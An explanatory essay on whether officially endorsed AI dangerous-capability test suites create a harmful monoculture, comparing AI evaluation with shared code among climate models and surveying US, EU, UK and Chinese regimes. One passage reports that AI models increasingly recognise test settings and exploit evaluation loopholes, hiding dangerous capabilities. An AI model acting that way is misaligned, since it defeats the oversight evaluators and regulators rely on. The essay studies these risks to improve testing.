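# Do Government-Endorsed AI Evaluation Suites Create a Harmful Monoculture?

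## Dangerous-capability tests, official endorsement and the climate comparison

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a pathogen or carrying out a cyberattack. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside groups run them too. The results bear on whether a company releases a model, how heavily it guards the model and, in some places, whether it has met its legal duties. Governments have also begun to favour some tests over others. In an evaluation monoculture, most evaluators (the organisations that test AI models) rely on the same tests or methods, so they share the same errors and one flaw can mislead all of them at once. The question here is whether official favour creates such a monoculture, and whether the monoculture does harm.

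Climate scientists faced a similar problem earlier. Many climate models built by different research centres share code, so agreement among them can be weaker evidence than it seems. Climate scientists have spent about fifteen years working out how much weaker, and AI testers can borrow from that work, within limits.

### The parts of a test

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the idea, separates dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to do harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties dangerous-capability tests to a threshold, the level of ability at which access to a model would significantly help someone cause severe harm. Testers can rarely check that threshold directly, since nobody will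 let an amateur try to build a weapon with a model's help. They set proxy tasks and infer from the results whether the model has reached the threshold.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) objects to the label "dangerous capability" and argues that most capabilities are dangerous in some application. Breaking into a computer, in its view, is an ordinary skill applied to a dangerous end. The objection is fair, and it matters particularly for official tests because somebody has to decide which applications to list, and evaluators who all use the same list will leave out the same dangers.

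A test has four parts: the tasks, the elicitation (the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out the most a model can do), the grading rule and the pass mark. An evaluation suite is a set of such tests, and a canonical suite is one that a government treats as the standard.

One dangerous-capability test is the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies to 13 AI models. It has 100 written questions on laboratory work with human pathogens, including troubleshooting failed experiments. Elicitation was light. Models answered one question at a time at the highest reasoning setting, without tools or worked examples, and each took the test three times. A model earns a point only if it picks every correct statement from a list and no incorrect one, and accuracy is the share of all answers across the three runs that earn a point. Guessing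 rarely works, since a coin toss for each statement gives the right answer on average once in 16 tries for a list of four and once in 1,024 for a list of ten. A refusal also scores zero, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that doesn't know.

Small choices in the software also matter. Reflection AI used Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Inspect shows models an answer format containing a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign into their answers, so the software treated clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before grading. An evaluator who used Inspect and missed the problem would have underrated the same models.

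The pass mark is a separate decision. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. The human reference is 31%, which is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. Beam scored highest, but its developer rates its biological risk as "Limited" because it found no material change compared with other models whose weights anyone can already download. A regulator could instead set the pass mark at the human reference, and all 13 models would fail.

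AISI's hacking exercise, "The Last Ones", takes place on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model must complete a chain of 32 steps, from gaining a first foothold to stealing protected data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps are grouped into nine milestones, and the model runs as an agent in a loop, with standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the exercise on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It reached step 17 on average and finished the whole chain in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

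They attach no pass mark to that result, but they state that a complete solve indicates the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, once somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

Elicitation can outweigh the other three parts. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the Anthropic model fails a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model completes "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. AISI also explains there that it caps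 a separate set of shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens and runs them with simple agent software so that it can compare models over time, even though the cap understates what they can do. Anyone who designs a common suite faces the same trade-off, because identical conditions make scores comparable but suit some models badly.

### Four strengths of endorsement

Endorsement means any official act that favours a test. Such acts come in four strengths.

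The mildest form of endorsement is a recommendation. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, sets out practices that evaluators may adopt or ignore. Recommendations can also name particular tools. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives outside evaluators advice from ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It names two software frameworks as examples, Inspect and Moonshot (no relation to the company behind Kimi K3), on the grounds that shared software reduces the bugs that come with writing one's own and lets others repeat the work.

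A government can go further and build or buy a test. "The Last Ones" was built by a government, and CAISI now uses it as well as AISI, so one exercise informs two governments. The US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, also runs a voluntary programme that supplies "common data, metrics and scoring" (Defense One, 2026). Its first tasks are in image analysis and have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

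The next step is to require testing by law. A law that requires developers to test for a danger leaves the method open unless it also names the test.

A government endorses a test most strongly when it accepts a pass as proof of compliance. Lawyers call this a "presumption of conformity", which means that a company that meets a named standard is treated as obeying the law unless someone shows otherwise. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, told NIST in 2024 that developers had few incentives of this kind to follow voluntary guidance and needed them. In the same submission, Apollo made two requests that may conflict. It asked for common standards, because it feared the bar would otherwise be set too low, and for varied ways of testing each property, because variety gives more confidence in the results.

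Stronger endorsement generally gives evaluators more reason to avoid other tests. An evaluator who ignores a recommendation loses little, but one who turns down a free, well-made government test has to pay for a replacement. When a rule requires a named test, any other test is an added expense. Once passing the official test counts as proof, a second test has no legal value to the company and could create legal risk by finding a problem the official test missed. This order is not strict, since a good free tool may lead more evaluators to use the same methods than a vaguely worded law would.

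### Climate models and the "ensemble of opportunity"

A climate model is a computer program that applies physical laws to a grid of cells to calculate how the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice behave and interact. Modellers use approximations for processes that are too small for the grid, such as individual clouds, or too poorly understood. In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) stress that each model is a very large collection of such components, so two models can be independent in one respect and near-copies in another.

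Nobody can check a climate projection for 2100 against measurements today, so researchers run a collection of models, called an ensemble, on the same question and compare or average the results. Abramowitz and colleagues describe two hopes for ensembles: that agreement among the models will indicate a robust finding and, more ambitiously, that the spread of results will approximate the probability of each outcome. Averaging independent models can greatly reduce error. The average of $n$ uncorrelated errors of equal variance has $1/n$ of that variance, so averaging thirty models would shrink a typical error about five and a half times.

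The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate centres run the same experiments. CMIP5 and CMIP6 are its fifth and sixth rounds. Any institution with the resources and interest can contribute, and nobody selects the models to cover the range of reasonable ways to model the climate. Climate scientists call the result an "ensemble of opportunity". Many of the models are also related, because the centres share literature, approximations, data sets and some code.

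### How far the comparison carries

| Climate science | AI testing |
|---|---|
| Climate model | Test |
| Modelling centre | Evaluator |
| Future climate | What the AI model can really do |
| Component, such as the ocean code | Question set, agent software or grader |
| Past climate records | Abilities confirmed by other means |

In this comparison, an AI test corresponds to a climate model, and the AI model being tested corresponds to the climate, although the shared word "model" may suggest otherwise. Like climate models, AI tests are an ensemble of opportunity, since evaluators contribute what they have the staff and money to build. Two tests or two climate models can have shared ancestry, meaning that they descend from the same code, data or design. In both fields, success on known cases is a poor guarantee of success on new ones. Two climate models may reproduce today's climate equally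 well and still differ widely in climate sensitivity, the eventual warming a model gives for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

CMIP is a poor match for a canonical suite because it standardises the experiments but lets the climate models differ. Those models correspond to the tests used to evaluate AI, which a canonical suite standardises. The AI counterpart of CMIP would be several evaluators examining the same AI model for the same danger, each with its own test.

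The climate comparison is weakest in that AI models can respond to being tested, whereas the climate does not react to being modelled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that this awareness erodes trust in some assessments. If a model recognises a widely used test, every evaluator who relies on that test gets the same distorted result. Climate modellers also tune their models to the climate record, whereas an AI developer can train the model being studied on the test itself.

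Errors in AI testing are also asymmetric. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a solved task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, while a failed task sets no upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with better prompting, tools or training. In their example, a model from the GPT-4 generation exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The lower bound doesn't hold if the model found the answer online or exploited a bug in the test.

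Averaging climate models cancels some of their error, because one may run too warm and another too cool. Weak elicitation lowers every AI test result, so averaging cannot correct for it. The sensible way to summarise several sound tests is to report the highest ability that any of them has brought out. A different test might raise that maximum, but a copy of an existing test would add almost nothing to it.

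Safety decisions need the worst case anyway. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, but one run in ten completed all 32. If its true success rate is 10% per attempt, ten independent attempts would all fail with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and an evaluator could easily have reported that the model cannot complete the task. Ten straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26%, and an attacker can try many more than ten times.

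A monoculture therefore does harm mainly by giving false reassurance. One sound test that finds a dangerous ability is enough to justify concern. But when every test finds nothing, the conclusion that the ability is absent depends heavily on how different the tests were.

### The claim in four links

The case against official suites is a chain, and it fails if any link fails.

1. **Endorsement narrows methods.** When a government favours a suite, evaluators drop other tests or never build them. The opposite could happen too, if free official tools bring in new evaluators who then add tests of their own.
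2. **Narrow methods share errors.** Evaluators who use the same tasks, elicitation or graders go wrong on the same cases. The measure of this is error correlation, and how high it runs is a matter for data, because tests that look alike can still fail in different places.
3. **Shared errors make agreement misleading.** Five matching results may carry little more information than one. They mislead only people who count them as five, so this link depends on how regulators and companies read the evidence.
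4. **The harm outweighs the gains of a common suite.** Comparable scores, fewer home-made bugs and a floor under careless testing are real benefits. A monoculture might be worth having if the tests it replaces were bad enough.

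## What governments require or endorse as of December 2026

An official rule about testing can fix any or all of the duty to test, the method, the tasks and the pass mark. Evaluators can still test in quite different ways if the rule fixes only the duty, but they are close to running one suite if it fixes the tasks and the pass mark. Most governments that have acted so far either require testing without naming a test or have built tests that nobody has to use. The US government comes closest to having a canonical suite, with a secret benchmark of hacking ability. The European Union's rules on testing have more legal force, but many different suites could satisfy them.

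### The classified American benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the American signals-intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps protect civilian networks) share this work. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. The agencies must consult NIST, CAISI's parent, when they design the benchmark, but the order does not list NIST among the offices that the director consults about individual models.

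Participation is voluntary. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as covered. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", early users whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or clearance before release.

A model that crosses the threshold therefore gets a closer look, but nothing in the order stops its developer from releasing it. The more harmful error would be for a capable model to score below the threshold because of weak elicitation or a broken task, since the government would then have no reason to use its 30 days. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if the benchmark worked perfectly.

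The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that a White House official confirmed this on 3 August without giving details. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September. That month, a group of organisations argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it while drafting its own rules. The NSA's deputy director declined to name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in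 *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

Secrecy has mixed effects on the risk of monoculture. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, and other evaluators cannot copy the benchmark into their own suites. But outsiders can't find its bugs either. Reflection AI caught the stray dollar sign in Inspect because it could see the answer format. A developer also cannot tell how far its own hacking tests overlap with the NSA's, so it cannot know whether reassuring results on both are stronger evidence than a reassuring result on one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role as author and judge of the standard.

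The framework may not be fully voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins, and that these criteria will not go through the public comment usual for federal standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, go further and say that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That is hard to reconcile with the order's text. It could still be accurate if every large developer submits its models and waits for an answer, because passing the benchmark would then effectively be a condition of release, even though no law required it.

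### American promises, bills and state laws

The White House has also sought commitments on safety more generally. On 29 September, Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now accepted. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

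These promises don't specify a test, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors. Six auditors might use six different methods, or they might all use the same free tools, particularly if they have only weeks to prepare. The number of auditors would therefore be a poor guide to the variety of testing.

CAISI publishes guidance and runs tests, such as the joint exercise on Kimi K3, but it relies on companies' cooperation. Neither CAISI nor NIST's separate voluntary programme can currently require a developer to pass a dangerous-capability test before release.

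Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 may change that. Hashim and colleagues found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would do the testing, which is the important difference for monoculture.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Because the Act would rely on one tester and one set of standards, it is the American proposal most likely to produce a canonical suite with legal force. It would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models gain capabilities, which would depend on an agreed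 way to measure those gains. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also make release depend on official approval, but independent verification organisations would do the testing. They could use different methods unless the regulator required them all to use the same one. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on such organisations, and it contains no binding federal safety standards. The first version, from July, aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Differing state rules are inconvenient for companies, but they would let a state demand evidence that the federal regulator does not collect.

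California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and to report on those assessments when they release a new frontier model. It does not prescribe an evaluation suite. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules. A company could comply using tests that nobody else uses, which is good for variety but makes it hard for officials to compare results across companies.

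### The European Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes a firmer duty. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the EU market, to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Taken alone, that wording favours a common suite, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to meet the duty, gives providers far more choice in how they evaluate.

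Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories who follow it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on testing.

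Measure 3.2 of that chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It also lists human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task, and proxy evaluations that stand in for classified material. Companies may choose among these methods, but they must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. This requirement is the most direct safeguard against monoculture in any of the regimes, because a fixed suite can find only the problems its designers thought of.

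An appendix requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The elicitation must at least match what the relevant wrongdoers could achieve, and it must also match the tools and software with which people are expected to use the model. It would be hard to meet that requirement with a common suite that runs every model in one cheap, fixed set-up. AISI's shorter hacking tasks, which are capped at 2.5 million tokens, would probably not be enough on their own.

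Under Measure 4.1, each signatory sets its own pass mark by defining risk tiers, which must be based on capabilities, be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory must also allow a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. The Code does set a minimum list of dangers to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for others.

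Even so, signatories have reasons to converge on the same tests. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. A company would have to persuade the regulator that its test meets this definition, which would be easier with a well-known test than an unusual one. The Code also encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure to save effort.

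Under one provision of the Code, benchmark scores directly affect a company's legal obligations. A company can reduce some of its obligations by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Among other conditions, the newer model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences, on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. The Code does not name the benchmarks. If companies settled on the same few, several models could avoid closer scrutiny because of the same flaw.

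The Code may also be temporary. Under Article 55, companies can rely on it until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, and a company that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The standard could keep the Code's openness or specify particular protocols. The Act's phrase "standardised protocols and tools" would support specifying them.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has also set out to buy its own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9,080,000 in six lots. Five lots cover the four dangers on the Code's list plus "sociotechnical risks". Contractors for these lots must hold risk-modelling workshops, develop evaluation tools, write a reference procedure and reporting template for risk assessment, and monitor risks over time. The sixth lot pays for software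 that can test AI agents on many benchmarks.

The reference procedure may matter more than the tools, because a company that knows how the regulator will assess a risk has a strong reason to assess it the same way. Much also depends on whether the Commission keeps the tools private. Private tests would be harder to train against and could serve as a second opinion on the companies' own results. If the Commission publishes the tests, companies might adopt them as the safest interpretation of "state of the art".

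The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider. It has had only four months to establish how much variety in evaluations it will accept, and its staffing could influence that decision. When the Code came out, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But judging even 15 custom-made sets of evaluations takes experts in several fields, so an understaffed regulator would have a strong reason to prefer a common template.

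### Shared tools from Britain and the international network

Britain has no comparable duty to test. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter said that AISI has no regulation to enforce, but they cited its recruitment of experts as a model for the EU. AISI influences evaluation methods through its tests and software.

Inspect, which AISI released as open source in 2024, gives a model questions or tasks, provides tools where needed, and passes the output to a grader. Users can write their own tasks and graders, so two evaluators who use Inspect may have little in common beyond the software that runs their tests. A fault in that software can still affect both, as happened with the dollar sign. "The Last Ones" standardises more, because evaluators who adopt it also use the same tasks.

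The international network that names Inspect in its advice to evaluators used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have also run tests together. Their third joint exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The members aimed to improve test methods and did not certify any model. Such exercises are useful for finding out how much a change of settings, language or grader alters a result, but less useful for finding flaws in the tasks, because every member uses the same tasks.

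### China's rules for a question bank

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, came into force in November 2025. It mainly covers content safety, meaning whether a chatbot produces text that is illegal, discriminatory or otherwise forbidden. It is not a suite of dangerous-capability evaluations, but it is relevant to this comparison because it takes a different approach, combining common rules with separate questions.

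TC260-003, the February 2024 technical document from which the standard developed, required each provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, with at least 20 or 50 questions for each risk, depending on its category. Assessors drew at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. Separate banks tested whether the service refused the questions it should and answered the rest. The provider wrote or obtained the questions itself.

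All providers thus faced the same requirements for size, coverage and pass mark, but their questions differed, so a badly worded question in one company's bank did not affect the others. However, the 90% pass mark did not mean the same thing for every provider. A service that gives acceptable answers to 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones would pass only if no more than about 23% of the questions were hard. A provider that writes its own questions can therefore pass by keeping them easy. The shared list of 31 risk categories also gives every provider the same blind spots, however varied the questions are.

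GB/T 45654-2025 is formally a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates. In practice it carries more weight. Providers of public chatbots must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, and regulators have judged them against the standard's requirements.

### The regimes side by side

The table orders the regimes from weakest to strongest endorsement. It ranks the bills as if Congress had passed them.

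| Strength | Regime | What it fixes | Who sets it | Who applies it | A particular suite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Guidance from CAISI and the international network | Suggested methods | CAISI; network members | Any evaluator | No |
| Recommendation | White House accord | A promise to hire an auditor | White House and six companies | Companies and their auditors | No |
| Building or buying | US classified benchmark | Cyber tasks and a threshold, with no duty to take part | NSA, CISA and Treasury | NSA director | Yes |
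| Building or buying | AISI's Inspect | Software | AISI | Any evaluator | No |
| Building or buying | AISI's "The Last Ones" | Tasks, with no pass mark | AISI | AISI and CAISI | Yes |
| Building or buying | EU tender | Tools and a reference procedure | AI Office and contractors | AI Office | Yes, once the tools are in use |
| Legal requirement | California's SB 53 | A duty to assess risks and disclose the results | California legislature | Companies, with state checks | No |
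| Legal requirement | EU AI Act, Article 55 | A duty to evaluate | EU legislators | Companies, under the AI Office | No |
| Legal requirement | FRONTIER Act (bill) | A system of evaluations, with no binding safety standards | New Commerce regulator | Independent verifiers | Undecided |
| Proof of compliance | EU Code of Practice | Quality of method and a minimum list of dangers | Independent experts, with Commission approval | Companies, under the AI Office | No |
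| Proof of compliance, in practice | China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Rules for a question bank | National standards bodies | Providers, under the regulators | No |
| Proof of compliance | MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval before release | New Commerce regulator | Independent verifiers | Undecided |
| Proof of compliance | SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Safety standards for release | Commerce Department | Government evaluators | Likely |

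As of December 2026, no regime covered here imposes a legal duty to pass a single set of dangerous-capability tasks. The governments that require testing by law, or accept it as proof of compliance, have not named a suite, and those that have built or commissioned suites have not required anyone to pass them. The SAFE AI Act could create such a duty, as could a narrow European harmonised standard.

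For now, the classified American benchmark deserves the most attention because it is the only official suite whose result determines how a government treats a model, though no developer has to submit to it. AISI's exercises don't trigger any government action by themselves. If today's rules are narrowing evaluation methods, it must be mainly because companies choose tests that are convenient, inexpensive and, they guess, acceptable to a regulator.

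## How shared code makes climate models resemble one another

CMIP lets climate centres use whatever code they like, but they share a lot of it, largely because good components are expensive to build and other centres already have ones that work. The same reasons may now be drawing AI companies to the same tests. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla et al., 2026) reports that CMIP offers over 84 models from at least 43 institutes, but that fewer of them are independent. The number of independent models depends on which models are related and whether related models give similar results.

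### How centres come to share code

A climate model couples separate programs for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. A centre can write some of these and borrow the rest. Many models, including the UK's HadGEM3, use the same ocean program, NEMO. Centres also share smaller pieces of code. Several American models, as well as Canadian, British and Norwegian ones, use a scheme called McICA to calculate how radiation passes through a cloudy atmosphere.

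A centre can also take a nearly complete model and modify it. FIO-ESM, a Chinese model, has the same atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code as the American CCSM4, and adds a treatment of ocean surface waves. This is a sensible route for a newer group that has a supercomputer but few modellers, and it lets more countries take part. It also adds another model to the count without adding much new information about, say, clouds. Established centres similarly produce variants of their own models. The German MPI-ESM1.2 comes in high-resolution and low-resolution versions, and EC-Earth3 has a variant with interactive vegetation. In a simple average, each version counts as much as a model written from scratch.

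Sometimes one group publishes its equations for a process and another group writes its own code for them. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a climate service at the University of Victoria in Canada, counts this as a form of code sharing too. The two programs might have no lines in common, but a mistake in the equations would affect both.

Tuning can also make models more alike. Modellers adjust uncertain parameters, typically those for clouds, convection and the air near the ground, to make the model agree better with observations. Centres use many of the same observations, so tuning can lead even models that share no code to simulate today's climate similarly. Katzenberger and colleagues warn that modellers often evaluate a model against the data they used to tune it, so a better score may be due more to tuning than to better physics. Some of the reference data also come partly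 from models. In a reanalysis, for instance, scientists feed measurements into a weather or climate model to fill the gaps between them.

Tuning can also make related models less alike, because each centre has to adjust a borrowed component until it works with the rest of its own model.

### Reading kinship from output

One way to find related models is to compare their output. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) used control simulations, which hold outside influences such as greenhouse gases constant and let the model's climate fluctuate by itself. They measured how much the models differed in how surface temperature, or rain and snowfall, varied across places and over time. Then they applied hierarchical clustering, a method that joins the two most similar models, then the next most similar models or groups, until every model is on a single tree.

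The method uses no information about who built which model, but the tree still placed models close together if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmosphere model, or were successive versions of one model. Researchers already knew of many of these relationships, so the result was a good check that related models produce similar output.

*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) extended the work to CMIP5, then the new round of models. Most of these models had strong ties to their predecessors, and some also shared ideas and code with other models. The new models matched observations better than the old ones, and the worst-performing models had disappeared.

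That improvement makes resemblance harder to interpret. Models that get closer to the real climate also get closer to each other, so some of the similarity may be progress. Abramowitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a map on which each model is a point and the distance between two points shows how much their output differs. Two models that lie close together look like near-duplicates until the observations are added to the map. If the observations fall between them, they look like two good models that have approached the truth from different sides.

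Comparing the models' errors avoids much of this difficulty. In *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation*, Brands examined how well CMIP5 and CMIP6 models reproduce the recurring types of atmospheric circulation over a region. He mapped each model's errors and calculated the correlations between the maps. The comparatively strong correlations were between models with similar atmospheric components. Shared errors are more useful evidence for AI testing than general resemblance, because two tests do no harm by agreeing on the right answer.

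How similar climate models appear also depends on the statistic used to compare them. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to identify CMIP6 models from daily SLP maps*, a neural network had to recognise which of 16 climate models, or a reanalysis, had produced a single map of sea-level pressure over the North Atlantic. The models' average pressure patterns were very similar, but the network could still identify most of the models in summer, though it did less well in other seasons. Comparing only the average maps would therefore have made the models seem more alike than they are. The network also identified groups of sister models. Brunner and Sippel did related work with single-day temperature maps in *Identifying climate models based on their daily output using machine learning*.

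### Reading kinship from history

The alternative is to find out how the models were built. *Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections* (Boé, 2018) counts how many of four components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) different models share, then compares that count with how similar the models' results are, both for the average climate and for future changes.

The more components two models shared, the closer their results were. Even a single shared component generally had a visible effect, both globally and regionally. The data did not show reliably that any one component mattered more than the others. The similarity in projected future changes is particularly important because tuning to the same records could explain why two models agree about the present climate, but it explains less well why they agree about a future that nobody has measured.

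Boé used version numbers to decide whether two components were the same. He treated a change in the major version number as a new component but ignored minor changes, so the land models CLM4 and CLM4.5 counted as one. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that centres probably don't number their versions consistently, so two components with the same major number may differ more than two with different numbers. Random mistakes in classifying components would tend to weaken any measured relationship between shared components and similar results, so it is somewhat reassuring that Boé found one anyway.

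A more serious concern is that models that share components often come from the same centre, with the same staff and tuning habits, so the number of shared components may partly measure those influences. Boé's finding is good evidence that models with shared components tend to produce similar results, but it doesn't establish how much of the similarity the code causes.

Not all shared code is a problem. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Models that share these equations are not dependent in a worrying sense, because the physics is well established. Dependence becomes a concern where observations allow several reasonable approaches, as they do for clouds, and the centres have all picked the same one. The same distinction applies to AI tests. Two evaluators can both calculate accuracy as correct answers divided by total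 answers without causing a problem, but relying on the same unchecked grader may be a serious one.

Katzenberger and colleagues report Boé's argument that similarity of code is a better guide to dependence between models than similarity of results. Code similarity is harder to measure because centres write in different programming languages, and some withhold their code or restrict its use. Comparing results requires only the data that centres already publish through CMIP.

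### A family tree of 167 models

*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) uses published literature to reconstruct the ancestry of 167 models from 38 centres. Of these, 114 had taken part in the third, fifth or sixth round of CMIP. The genealogy follows the models' atmospheric physics because, according to Eos, scientists think this part, especially the treatment of clouds, contributes most to uncertainty in climate sensitivity. Two models with the same ocean code but unrelated atmospheric physics would therefore belong to different families.

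The paper's abstract and Eos both give 12 main families, while the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's summary gives 14. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement. The two largest families descend from the Community Climate Model (CCM), an open-source American model, and from the models of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They have a common ancestor and split in the 1980s. Kuma and colleagues treat them as separate because both are so large. Together they would form a single family of 31 CMIP6 models.

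By their count, the three largest families supplied about 70% of the models in CMIP6, up from 52% in CMIP5, although CMIP had no policy of favouring those families' code.

To find out whether this concentration affected the results, Kuma and colleagues recalculated the averages in two ways. Family weighting splits each family's weight equally among its models, so a model from a large family counts for less. Ancestry weighting starts with the oldest models and divides their weight among their descendants at each split, so models on a branch that splits again each get less weight than a model on a branch that doesn't.

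The way related models are counted can change an average. In an invented example, six closely related models each give a climate sensitivity of 5°C, and four unrelated models each give 3°C. The simple average is 4.2°C, but it falls to 3.4°C if the six related models together count as one.

The actual change in CMIP6 was smaller, with both methods lowering the average climate sensitivity by about 0.25°C. In CMIP5 they made almost no difference. (Kuma and colleagues used "effective" climate sensitivity, which researchers estimate from 150 simulated years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, because a model can take thousands of simulated years to settle fully.) The reduction came mainly from clouds. As the planet warms, clouds change in ways that can amplify or dampen the warming, and clouds in the large families' models tended to amplify it more than those in the other models.

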